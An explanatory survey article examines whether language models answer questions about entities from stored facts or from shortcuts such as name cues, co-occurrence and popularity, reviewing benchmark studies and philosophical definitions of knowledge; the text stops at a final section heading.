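# Do language models answer questions about entities from knowledge or from shortcuts?

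## What it means to answer from knowledge rather than a shortcut

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it will probably continue with "Sweden", which is where Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, was born. The training text may have mentioned her birthplace so often that the model stored the fact. Or the model may have stored nothing about Lindgren, and produced "Sweden" because people called Astrid, and people called Lindgren, are mostly Swedish. Both routes give the right answer for the novelist, but relying on the name would give the wrong one for a namesake born in Minnesota. The example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* by Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), which presents a method for sorting a model's predictions by how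 the model produced them.

An *entity* is a particular named thing, such as a person, river, company or drug. Researchers usually write a fact about an entity as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden), and a question as a triple with the object left blank. *Stored knowledge*, which much of the literature calls parametric knowledge, means the facts a model can produce from its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) without consulting a document or running a search. A *closed-book question* is one the model must answer from stored knowledge alone.

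A *surface cue* is a feature of the question's wording or the entity's name that correlates with the answer without stating it. A Swedish-sounding name is a surface cue to a Swedish birthplace, and fame can be a cue to size. A *shortcut*, or heuristic, is a way of answering that relies on a surface cue instead of knowledge of the fact.

Saynova and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from both exact recall and guesswork. In exact recall, the model has memorised the whole triple and retrieves it. A model takes a shortcut when it predicts that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean, or when it completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London so often follows "was born in", whoever the sentence is about. In guesswork, the question calls for a city and the model produces one, but little favours that city over the others. A single prediction can presumably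 mix these, as when a faint memory and a suggestive name both favour the same answer.

### Why accuracy cannot separate them

A high score on a large set of questions doesn't show that a model answers from knowledge, because a good cue also gives the right answer most of the time, which is why training picks it up. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Testing it on any number of pictures with the original layout would not have revealed this.

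The same point holds for questions about entities, and a little arithmetic shows how badly a plain accuracy score can mislead. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and follows a cue on all the others, and suppose the cue points to the right answer on a share *v* of the questions. Then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*v*

With *k* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.8, the model scores 92%, getting 60% of the questions right from knowledge and another 32% from the cue. A model with *k* = 0 that only follows the cue scores 80%, just 12 points lower. The 92% score also does not determine *k*. A model with *k* = 0.2 and a cue that is right 90% of the time gets the same score, as does a model with *k* = 0.84 and a cue that is right half the time.

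The two models can be distinguished by their scores on *cue-conflict questions*, where the cue points to the wrong answer. In the example, these questions make up a fifth of the test. The first model scores 60% on them and the cue-follower scores 0%.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that knowledge is always right, though a model can store an error from its training text. The second is that knowledge is independent of the cue, so the model is as likely to know the answer when the cue misleads as when it helps. The second assumption greatly affects the scores. Suppose the model still knows 60% of the answers, but only to questions where the cue was right anyway. Its accuracy is then 80% overall and 0% on cue-conflict questions, the same as for the model that knows nothing. If the known answers instead include every cue-conflict question, the model scores 100% on both measures.

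Tests that try to separate knowledge from shortcuts also assume that a model uses a fact whenever it has it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes cases where a model has the relevant facts but doesn't use them, in comparisons such as which of two rivers is longer. The tester must also have thought of the right cue. A question whose correct answer conflicts with what the name suggests may still agree with another cue that nobody controlled for, which is roughly what happened in the first round of research.

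### How the question arose

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in a blank correctly. To build their benchmark, LAMA, they took fact triples (subject, relation, object), mostly from Wikidata, and turned each into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model got a point if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. They found that BERT-large, a fill-in-the-blank model with 340 million parameters (adjustable weights), tiny by current standards, held relational knowledge comparable to a database that standard software had extracted from text. They also argued that their scores were a lower bound, since a better-worded sentence might draw out facts that their own wording had missed.

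Under this definition, a correct answer does not count as knowledge if it came from somewhere else. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates this with a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but says Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant scores 50%, but the second answer makes the first look like a guess based on Jean being a typical French name. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all of them French-speaking actors.

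To measure the effect, they deleted from LAMA the questions whose names gave too much away, and called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters:

- The string filter removed any question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. That took out 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
- The person-name filter used BERT's own associations. For Jean Marais, they had BERT complete a sentence saying that Jean is a common name in some language, then did the same for Marais. If French was among the top three completions for either name, the question went. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

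BERT-base fell from 29.2% on the original questions to 20.2% on LAMA-UHN, and BERT-large from 30.6% to 23.0%. In the same paper, Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-base that replaced the written name with a vector, a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links. That version had no access to the name's spelling, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the deleted questions were not much easier for reasons unrelated to names, although the control is imperfect because the vectors add knowledge of their own.

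The loss also appeared in RoBERTa, a later model of the same family as BERT. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports scores for the base versions of both models, with LAMA split by the source of its facts. On a small set about places and dates of birth and death, BERT dropped from 11.4% to 5.7% and RoBERTa from 5.3% to 2.2%. On the larger Wikidata set, each lost a bit under a third of its score.

This doesn't show what share of BERT's right answers came from names. BERT may well have stored the fact that Tommy Nilsson's native language is Swedish, but the filter deletes that question because a right answer is poor evidence of whether BERT knows the fact. LAMA-UHN is a cleaner set of questions, but it also leaves out some that BERT can answer from real knowledge.

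Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, examined a different cue, the wording of the question. They found that in LAMA, the most common answer to a relation is correct for 22% of its questions on average, so a program could score 22% by always giving that answer, whatever the subject. BERT-large scored 30.36%. They then built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. The five most common answers cover under 8% of the questions in WIKI-UNI, compared with 48% in LAMA.

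The distribution of BERT-large's answers changed little between LAMA and WIKI-UNI, although the correct answers were distributed quite differently. Its five most frequent answers per relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, where its precision fell to 16.47%. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its answer distributions on the two datasets was above 0.8. Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, leaving only "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT's answers with those it gave when the name was visible. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They called the mechanism "guided guessing" because the wording of the question determines the range of likely answers and the subject only slightly influences which one BERT gives.

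This also weakens the lower-bound argument. Other researchers had by then found wordings that raised BERT's LAMA score from 30% to about 40%. The wordings that scored best were those whose default answers happened to resemble LAMA's answer key, so the gain did not show better access to stored facts. For the question of where a person worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.58%, while a sentence about citizenship scored zero.

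Putting ten solved examples before each question also raised BERT's precision, from 30.36% to 36.23%, because BERT learned from them what type of answer to give, such as a country or a musical instrument. The examples did little to help it choose among candidates of the right type, where the correct answer moved up the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%.

The evidence that BERT relies on shortcuts is strong, but the answer to the title's question is mixed. On WIKI-UNI, always giving the most common answer would score less than 2%, while BERT-large scored over 16%, so it was using some information from the subject. We can't tell from this dataset whether BERT knew a fact about the subject or guessed from its name, because WIKI-UNI balanced the answers but kept the helpful names. LAMA-UHN removed helpful names but didn't balance the answers. Some of the drop from 30% to 16% may also have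 happened because a dataset in which obscure towns are the answer as often as capitals probably contains more obscure facts. A model can fail on those without having guessed on the others.

BERT is an old model, so its scores don't show how often current models take shortcuts. The two basic research designs are still to remove questions whose answers a cue gives away and to break the link between cue and answer.

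### Whether a reliable cue counts as knowledge

So far "knowledge" has meant the stored fact, as opposed to a shortcut, but not everyone would draw the line there. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, worked out what each would require of a language model, and asked 105 people how far they agreed with each definition. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and a little over a third were computer scientists.

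| Definition | What it requires of the model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in a true statement and in all that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in a true statement, with a rationale that people can inspect | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge; no further analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
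| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that the model holds only because it aims at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Useful prediction | A belief that leads, most of the time, to other correct and relevant predictions | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

The sample included fewer than forty computer scientists, so each one accounts for more than two percentage points and the small differences mean little. The survey also left the consistency requirement out of its description of true belief, which may have made that definition seem less demanding than it is.

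The same answers can count as knowledge under one definition and not under another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, whether platypuses are mammals. It said that they are and that they have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not. Under the true-belief definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because it holds a belief that contradicts this. Under the useful-prediction definition it does know, because its mistaken rule about eggs is right for nearly all mammals. It also meets the justification definition, because it soundly explained why platypuses are mammals when told to explain step by step.

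All of the serious candidate definitions exclude a lucky guess, but a shortcut is harder to exclude. A model that infers "Sweden" from Lindgren's name is confident, gives the same answer each time, and is usually right about such people. It can pass the true-belief test, because everything that follows from a Swedish birthplace (that Lindgren was born in Europe, for instance) fits the name equally well. It might even offer a justification. The virtue definition rules out the shortcut, because under it a belief that is true by accident isn't knowledge. In an old example from philosophy, a man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. His belief is true and he had a reason for it, but the sheep had nothing to do with the reason. Lindgren's actual birth has about as little to do with the model's answer.

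The best defence of relying on cues comes from psychology. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer argued that a simple cue can be a rational basis for judgement if it suits the environment. Their example is the *recognition heuristic*, in which someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that it scores higher on the quantity in question. They asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego. All of the Germans did, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio.

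In the main city-size experiment, 22 students in Chicago chose the larger city in pairs drawn from the biggest cities in Germany. When students recognised only one of the two, they chose it 90% of the time on average. Another 52 students were tested on cities in both countries, and scored 71.1% on American cities and 71.4% on German ones. They knew far more about the American cities, but this didn't raise their score because they had heard of all of them and so couldn't use recognition as a cue.

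The cue works because bigger cities appear in the news more often. The number of *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned a German city correlated at 0.70 with its population, and at 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. A language model learns from text with this kind of regularity, so it is reasonable for the model to pick it up. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses language models as a source of such regularities to build models that predict people's choices.

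Accuracy can even rank a shortcut above knowledge, as Goldstein and Gigerenzer's accuracy formula shows. They imagine two sisters who are asked which city is larger in every possible pair of 100 German cities. One sister recognises all the cities and uses what else she knows about them to pick the larger one 60% of the time. The other recognises only 50. When she recognises just one city in a pair, she picks it, and she is right 80% of the time. This happens in 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs. In another 1,225 pairs she recognises both cities and gets 60% right, and in the remaining 1,225 she recognises neither and gets half right by guessing. Her total is almost 68%, compared with 60% for her better-informed sister.

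Most people who recognise Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so choosing Berlin as the larger of two cities doesn't prove that they relied on recognition (Oppenheimer, 2003). As in the Lindgren problem, the fact and the cue lead to the same answer. When an experiment paired real cities with invented ones, people judged the invented cities larger, which they would never do if they relied on recognition alone.

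The 2002 paper also contains something close to a cue-conflict test. The experimenters taught 21 students that German cities with a major-league soccer team tend to be larger, and that certain familiar cities had no team. Then they paired those familiar cities with unfamiliar ones, choosing the pairs so that the unfamiliar city was larger half of the time. The students still chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases. In another experiment, 16 residents of Munich repeatedly saw the names of American cities over four weeks, without learning anything about the cities' sizes. By the end, they preferred a city they had met only in the laboratory to a completely new one 74% of the time, and their accuracy on repeated questions had fallen from 74.8% to 71.3%.

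Reliabilism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is. In principle, then, a belief about someone's birthplace that comes from reading their name is justified if reading names gets birthplaces right often enough. But Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that any belief-forming process belongs to many types at once, and the theory has to say which type counts. "Inferring a language from a name" may work well across Wikipedia and terribly for French actors with foreign-sounding names. In the accuracy formula, *v* therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the model, and whoever assembles the questions determines its value. So a cue can be a sound basis for an estimate about people with Swedish names in general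 but weak support for a flat statement about one of them.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the difference without having to settle what counts as "knowledge". The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" can come from a calibrated instrument, or from a language model that has seen many such sentences and produces a number that fits the pattern. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but the cases differ in whether an error could have been detected before the sentence was produced. According to Reynolds, a model trained only on text has at most an inherited form of this error correction, because it can retain corrections that people made in the source texts but cannot be corrected by changes in the world after training.

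Even the inherited version distinguishes the two ways of reaching the answer "Sweden". If Lindgren had been born in Copenhagen and every biography in the training text said so, a model that recalls the fact would answer "Denmark", but a model that infers the answer from her name would still answer "Sweden".

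## What training data shows about name frequency and co-occurrence

If a developer has published a large model's training text, researchers can count the names and words in it, even though they can't rewrite every biography of Astrid Lindgren and retrain the model to see whether its answer changes. They mostly measure *training exposure*, which is how often an entity's names occur in the text, and *co-occurrence*, which is the appearance of two names or words in the same stretch of text, such as a sentence or a document.

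Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognises mentions of entities to search 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these would be the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

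Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers often use an entity's *popularity* (how well known it is), usually estimated from Wikipedia page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset of 14,000 questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, its davinci-003 version answered 19% correctly. Larger models did better mainly on popular entities. On those same 4,000 questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion.

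In PopQA, models answered questions about who directed a film more accurately when the film was more popular, as one would expect if they had to remember the answer. Questions about which country something is in were an exception. The models did well on these regardless of popularity, probably because they worked out the country from the name, which is just as easy for an obscure village as for a famous one. Accuracy that stays high as popularity falls may therefore be a sign of a shortcut, but it could also occur because texts tend to state the fact whenever they mention the entity.

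Newer models still have this problem. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state what they knew about 500 entities drawn at random from Wikipedia, then compared the output with facts from Wikipedia and the web. No model produced more than 35% of those facts. This probably understates what the models have stored, because a model asked an open question can omit facts it would get right if asked directly.

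### Rare entities and hard questions

A drop in accuracy from famous to obscure entities doesn't prove that rarity is the cause, because the questions differ too. People may ask where a famous singer was born but ask something more technical about an obscure chemical company. In that case, a model would do worse on the question about the company even if both entities appeared equally often in its training data.

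Kandpal and colleagues had already offered two replies to this. One was that people answering the same kind of question were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. It shows that the answers are easy to look up, but they may still be hard to remember.

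They also replied with an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference. Both did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, and the deletion had little effect there.

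Training a model twice is expensive, and infeasible for most large models. In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead controlled the questions, by asking the same one about a common entity and a rare entity. They took pairs of entities of the same kind, such as two universities, from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a multiple-choice question that could be asked about either entity. They measured an entity's frequency by the number of relationships it has in DBpedia. This produced 283,455 pairs. Three postgraduate students checked a sample of 200 and judged 95.5% of them sound for both entities.

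All 16 models did worse on the rare entity. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.5%, GPT-4o-mini's from 84.8% to 72.8%, and Llama-3-8B's from 75.6% to 61.0%. Random guessing would score about 25%. The gaps in this setting ranged from 6 to 15 points, so rarity lowers accuracy even when the wording stays the same. These gaps are much smaller than those in the earlier studies, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the earlier effect came from harder questions, because the models here were newer and multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones.

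The control is also imperfect, because the number of relationships in DBpedia only approximates how often a model read about an entity. Multiple-choice questions can also contain cues. A model can choose where the Sydney O-Class Tram ran without knowing anything about trams if only one option contains the word "Sydney". Zong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to avoid such questions, but experts still found shortcuts in 9.4% of the otherwise sound questions in their sample.

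A second round, meant to catch lucky guesses, covered the questions where a model had been right but unsure, or wrong but confident. The model had to judge four statements, one for each option, as true or false, and it got credit only if all four judgements were correct. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 79.9% for common entities and 55.9% for rare ones, and GPT-4o-mini's fell to 71.0% and 38.3%.

Zong and colleagues read this as evidence that models' knowledge of rare facts is less robust. That is plausible, but requiring all four answers to be right also lowers every score and widens the gaps. If errors are independent, a model that judges 94% of individual statements correctly for common entities and 87% for rare ones will get all four right 78% and 57% of the time. The gap grows from 7 points to 21 with no change in how much the model guesses.

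### How well models judge popularity

A model can use fame as a cue only if it can tell which entities are famous. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested where such judgements come from. They used OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all the training text. The text contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and indexing it took a week on 16 machines.

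The researchers drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. They then counted how often each entity's remaining names occurred in the training text, and kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest for each type, 2,000 in all. For comparison, they added up each entity's Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text ends.

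They measured the models' popularity judgments in two ways. First, they had the model score each entity from 0 to 1,000 three times and averaged the results. Second, they had the model pick the more popular of two entities, and used a standard statistical method (the Bradley–Terry model) to turn these choices into a ranking. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with training exposure, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

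| Measure | All 2,000 entities | Rarest 200 of each type | Commonest 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Scores, OLMo-3-7B | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Scores, OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise choices, OLMo-3-7B | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise choices, OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The larger model's pairwise choices best track how often names appear in the training data. Models therefore encode name frequency fairly well, and asking them to compare names reveals it better than asking for a score directly.

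The figures for all 2,000 entities look better than they would for an ordinary sample, however, because the selection included only the two extremes, which are easy to rank against each other. Among the rarest entities, even the best correlation is about 0.3. Some of this weakness is expected, since the counts in that group cover a narrow range and a few chance mentions can change the order. The correlation between page views and exposure is even weaker, at 0.003 for rare people and slightly below zero for rare locations. Studies like PopQA use page views as a stand-in for what a model has read. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are nearly useless for ranking obscure people or places against each other.

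Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. Their table doesn't establish this, because it gives only correlations with exposure, and none between the judgements and page views. For people, exposure correlates at 0.837 with the larger model's pairwise choices and at 0.820 with page views. Given those two figures, the correlation between the choices and page views could be anywhere from 0.37 to almost 1, so the choices could follow page views more closely than exposure.

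This study covers judgements of popularity and includes no factual questions. A model can know that Berlin is more famous than Bonn and also know the population of both. Testing whether models rely on fame when they should use such facts requires questions for which the more famous entity is the wrong answer.

### Co-occurrence as a shortcut

A model's accuracy on a question depends more on how often the entities in the question and answer appear together in its training data than on how often either appears alone. When Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. For example, training on many documents about Dante doesn't help a model answer where he was born unless some of them mention Florence.

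When many training documents contain both names, the text may have stated the fact many times, or the names may often have appeared together for other reasons. In a sample of 300 trivia questions, each checked against one matching document, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had something relevant, and the rest had nothing relevant. The retraining experiment has the same ambiguity, because deleting every document with both names removes those that state the fact as well as those that only mention the names together.

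Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, examined co-occurrence as a shortcut. In their made-up example, "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" only 19 times, so a model that relies on co-occurrence would give Toronto as the capital. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and three smaller GPT-Neo models on questions from LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank benchmark. They counted co-occurrences in the Pile, the training data for all four models.

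One baseline is a program that doesn't use the meaning of the question. Given a subject and a list of possible answers for that type of question, it picks the answer that appears with the subject in the most documents. It got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J did when choosing from the same lists. GPT-J's score alone therefore can't rule out that it works like the program, but the match doesn't show that it does, since the two could get different questions right.

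In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. For example, when asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered Google, but the answer in LAMA is Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. GPT-J also answered Tokyo (43 documents) instead of Kyoto (14) for where Yutaka Abe died, and London (246) instead of Detroit (19) for where Tim Mitchell was born. The share of such errors was 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, and 0% for facts whose right answer appears in every document about the subject.

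Those last two figures are partly true by construction. If the right answer appears in all of the subject's documents, no wrong answer can appear in more of them, and if it appears in almost none, nearly any wrong answer will appear in more. The frequency of the wrong answers is better evidence. Even for the facts with the rarest right answers, GPT-J's wrong answer appeared on average in 26% of the documents that mention the subject, while the right answer appeared in about 1%. Errors that co-occur with the subject this often are hard to explain unless the association influenced the model's answers.

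Kang and Choi fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Overall accuracy rose a lot, but the models still struggled with facts whose subject and answer rarely co-occur in the Pile, even when those facts were among the examples. Removing the examples with the highest co-occurrence helped GPT-J learn the rare facts it was shown, but made it worse on common facts and didn't help with rare facts it wasn't shown. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also less accurate on facts with lower co-occurrence, though the researchers had to use counts from the Pile because OpenAI had not published its own data. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu also found that models struggle to learn new facts from a small number of texts. They attribute this to a bias towards learning which words go together instead of how the entities are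 related.

### From correlation to cause

In all of this, the counts and the answers merely go together. Something else might drive both, as when a fact is important, so that people write about it often and also phrase it clearly. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the effect of the counts themselves without training any model again on altered text. They considered three heuristics:

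- **Exact match:** the model completes a sentence that it saw word for word in training.
- **Pattern and object:** the model gives the answer that most often follows the wording of the question, whoever the subject is.
- **Subject and object:** the model gives the answer that most often appears with the subject, whatever the question is.

Their method borrows from medicine and economics, where researchers often can't run an experiment and have to make do with records. They drew a diagram of what they thought influences what, and used it to decide which variables to hold fixed. The estimate then comes from a standard formula:

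P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all values z

For the subject-and-object heuristic, X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that answer, and Z is the number of sentences that contain both the subject and the answer, grouped into five ranges. The notation "do(X)" means setting X by intervention, as in an experiment. The effect is the difference in Y between setting X to true and setting it to false.

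In the training text, the web browser Safari, for example, shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The counts are close, but Apple is the name that appears with Safari most often. If a model answers with the most frequent companion much more often than with a close runner-up, across many such pairs, then ranking first seems to matter apart from the count itself.

Safari is an Apple product, so a model that has learned this fact will also answer "Apple". To account for this, Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 sentences that call for the same type of answer but have a different meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". If a model still answers "France", its answer does not depend on what the sentence means. They also applied the method to a hypothetical model that always gives the correct answer from the database. The effect was 0.23 points, so answering correctly does not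 by itself register as a shortcut.

For BERT-base, the estimated effects were 3.0 points for exact match, 12.4 for pattern and object, and 18.5 for subject and object. BERT-large had a similar profile, as did 25 more copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points. In a version of RoBERTa trained for the study, the pattern and object effect was larger than the subject and object effect, at 16.6 points compared with 5.8. These models were trained on much the same text, so the counts in the training data don't determine which shortcut a model will learn.

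The averages also hide large differences between types of question. In the BERT copies, the effect of the subject's top companion was about 58 points for manufacturers and for capitals, but less than 2 for places of birth and almost nothing for occupations. With manufacturers, the answer is often part of the subject's name. A text that mentions the Fiat Multipla necessarily mentions Fiat, so co-occurrence and the spelling of the name are the same cue in such cases, and counting can't separate them. The paper opens with the example of a model that might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, but its estimate of that effect is among the smallest for places of birth.

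The estimates hold only if the diagram is right and includes everything that affects both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues say that nobody can test this assumption. They also accept that a model should make an educated guess about a fact it was never trained on, and that a co-occurrence effect is not a fault in that case. They argue that this doesn't apply here, because their facts come from Wikipedia, which the models were trained on. But a model doesn't retain everything in its training data, and when it hasn't retained a fact, it is in much the same position as if it had never been trained on it.

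### The same fact in two directions

Diego Maradona and Raul Maradona are brothers, but OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona and did not accept that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. Co-occurrence alone can't explain the difference, because the number of documents that mention both brothers is the same whichever one is named first.

The example comes from He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*. They collected four types of fact that are true in both directions or in neither: being siblings, being married, sharing a border and being twinned as towns. They counted how often each entity's names occur in Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of text released alongside the OLMo models. They then picked pairs in which one entity occurs more than 100,000 times and the other much less often, in some cases under 1,000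 times. For each fact, they tried up to 36 combinations of the two entities' names and counted the fact as recognised if the model accepted it with any of them.

OLMo2-32B and OLMo2-13B recognised more facts when the common entity came first. When both entities were common, the order made no significant difference. The significance test excluded pairs that the model recognised in both orders or in neither. It compared the number recognised only in one order (*a*) with the number recognised only in the other (*b*), using the statistic (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*), which is large when one number is much larger than the other.

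The result is about an imbalance between two names, whereas the usual finding is that models know less about rare entities. It also differs from the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". He et al. looked instead at what models had picked up from ordinary training text, and their explanation is that frequent and rare names tend to play different roles in it. Presumably a text that mentions both brothers is usually about Diego.

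This is strong evidence against the idea that a model either has a fact or lacks it. But all of the statements in the test are true, so a model could also produce this pattern if it were more likely to answer yes whenever a sentence starts with a famous name, without recalling anything better. Ruling this out would require false statements about the same people, such as an invented brother for each Maradona.

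### Two-step questions

Some questions describe an entity without naming it. For example, one asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering from knowledge requires knowing that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. But Johansson is American, so "United States" also appears often in text about her, and a model could get the answer right from that association without knowing either fact.

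SOCRATES, a dataset from 2024, is designed to prevent models from answering two-step questions by associating the first entity directly with the final answer. Each question combines a pair of known facts. The dataset excludes questions whose first entity and final answer appeared together in any of the 4.8 billion documents searched. It also excludes questions that a model could get right by guessing from part of the wording. The remaining 7,232 questions were used to test 41 models.

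The models had to answer without a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The creators also asked for each of the two facts separately, using *probe questions*, which are direct questions that check whether a model can state a fact that the main question needs. The success rate covers only the questions where the model knew both facts, so a failure means that the model had the facts but didn't combine them.

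The best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson example. The 80% figure is good evidence that models can combine two facts without having seen the result. The 5% figure shows how much an ordinary test could mislead, since a model that fails 95% of the time without the shortcut might still look competent on questions about Americans whose answer is the United States.

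It isn't clear why countries are so much easier than years. One possibility is that the search removed only one kind of shortcut. Names often suggest a country but hardly ever a year. If a model infers the country of a person called Lindgren from the name, it will pass the probe question and have the intermediate answer it needs for the main question without having stored the fact. The search would not detect this because it looked only for documents that link the first entity with the final answer.

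Searching documents also leaves some doubt about what a model has read, since most developers keep their training text private. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts, which no earlier document can contain. After fine-tuning on such facts, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented ones when they had to answer directly. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. In those cases the models clearly put two facts together, because they can't have memorised an answer that depends on a newly invented fact. The failures show that a model can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them in a direct answer.

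Newer models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post from January 2026, describes a test with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Co-occurrence is unlikely to help with such contrived questions. Their intermediate answer is a number, so they resemble the year questions in SOCRATES more than the country questions. But the two tests differ in their questions and scoring, so the gap between 5% and 60% does not measure progress.

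### What a count can establish about one answer

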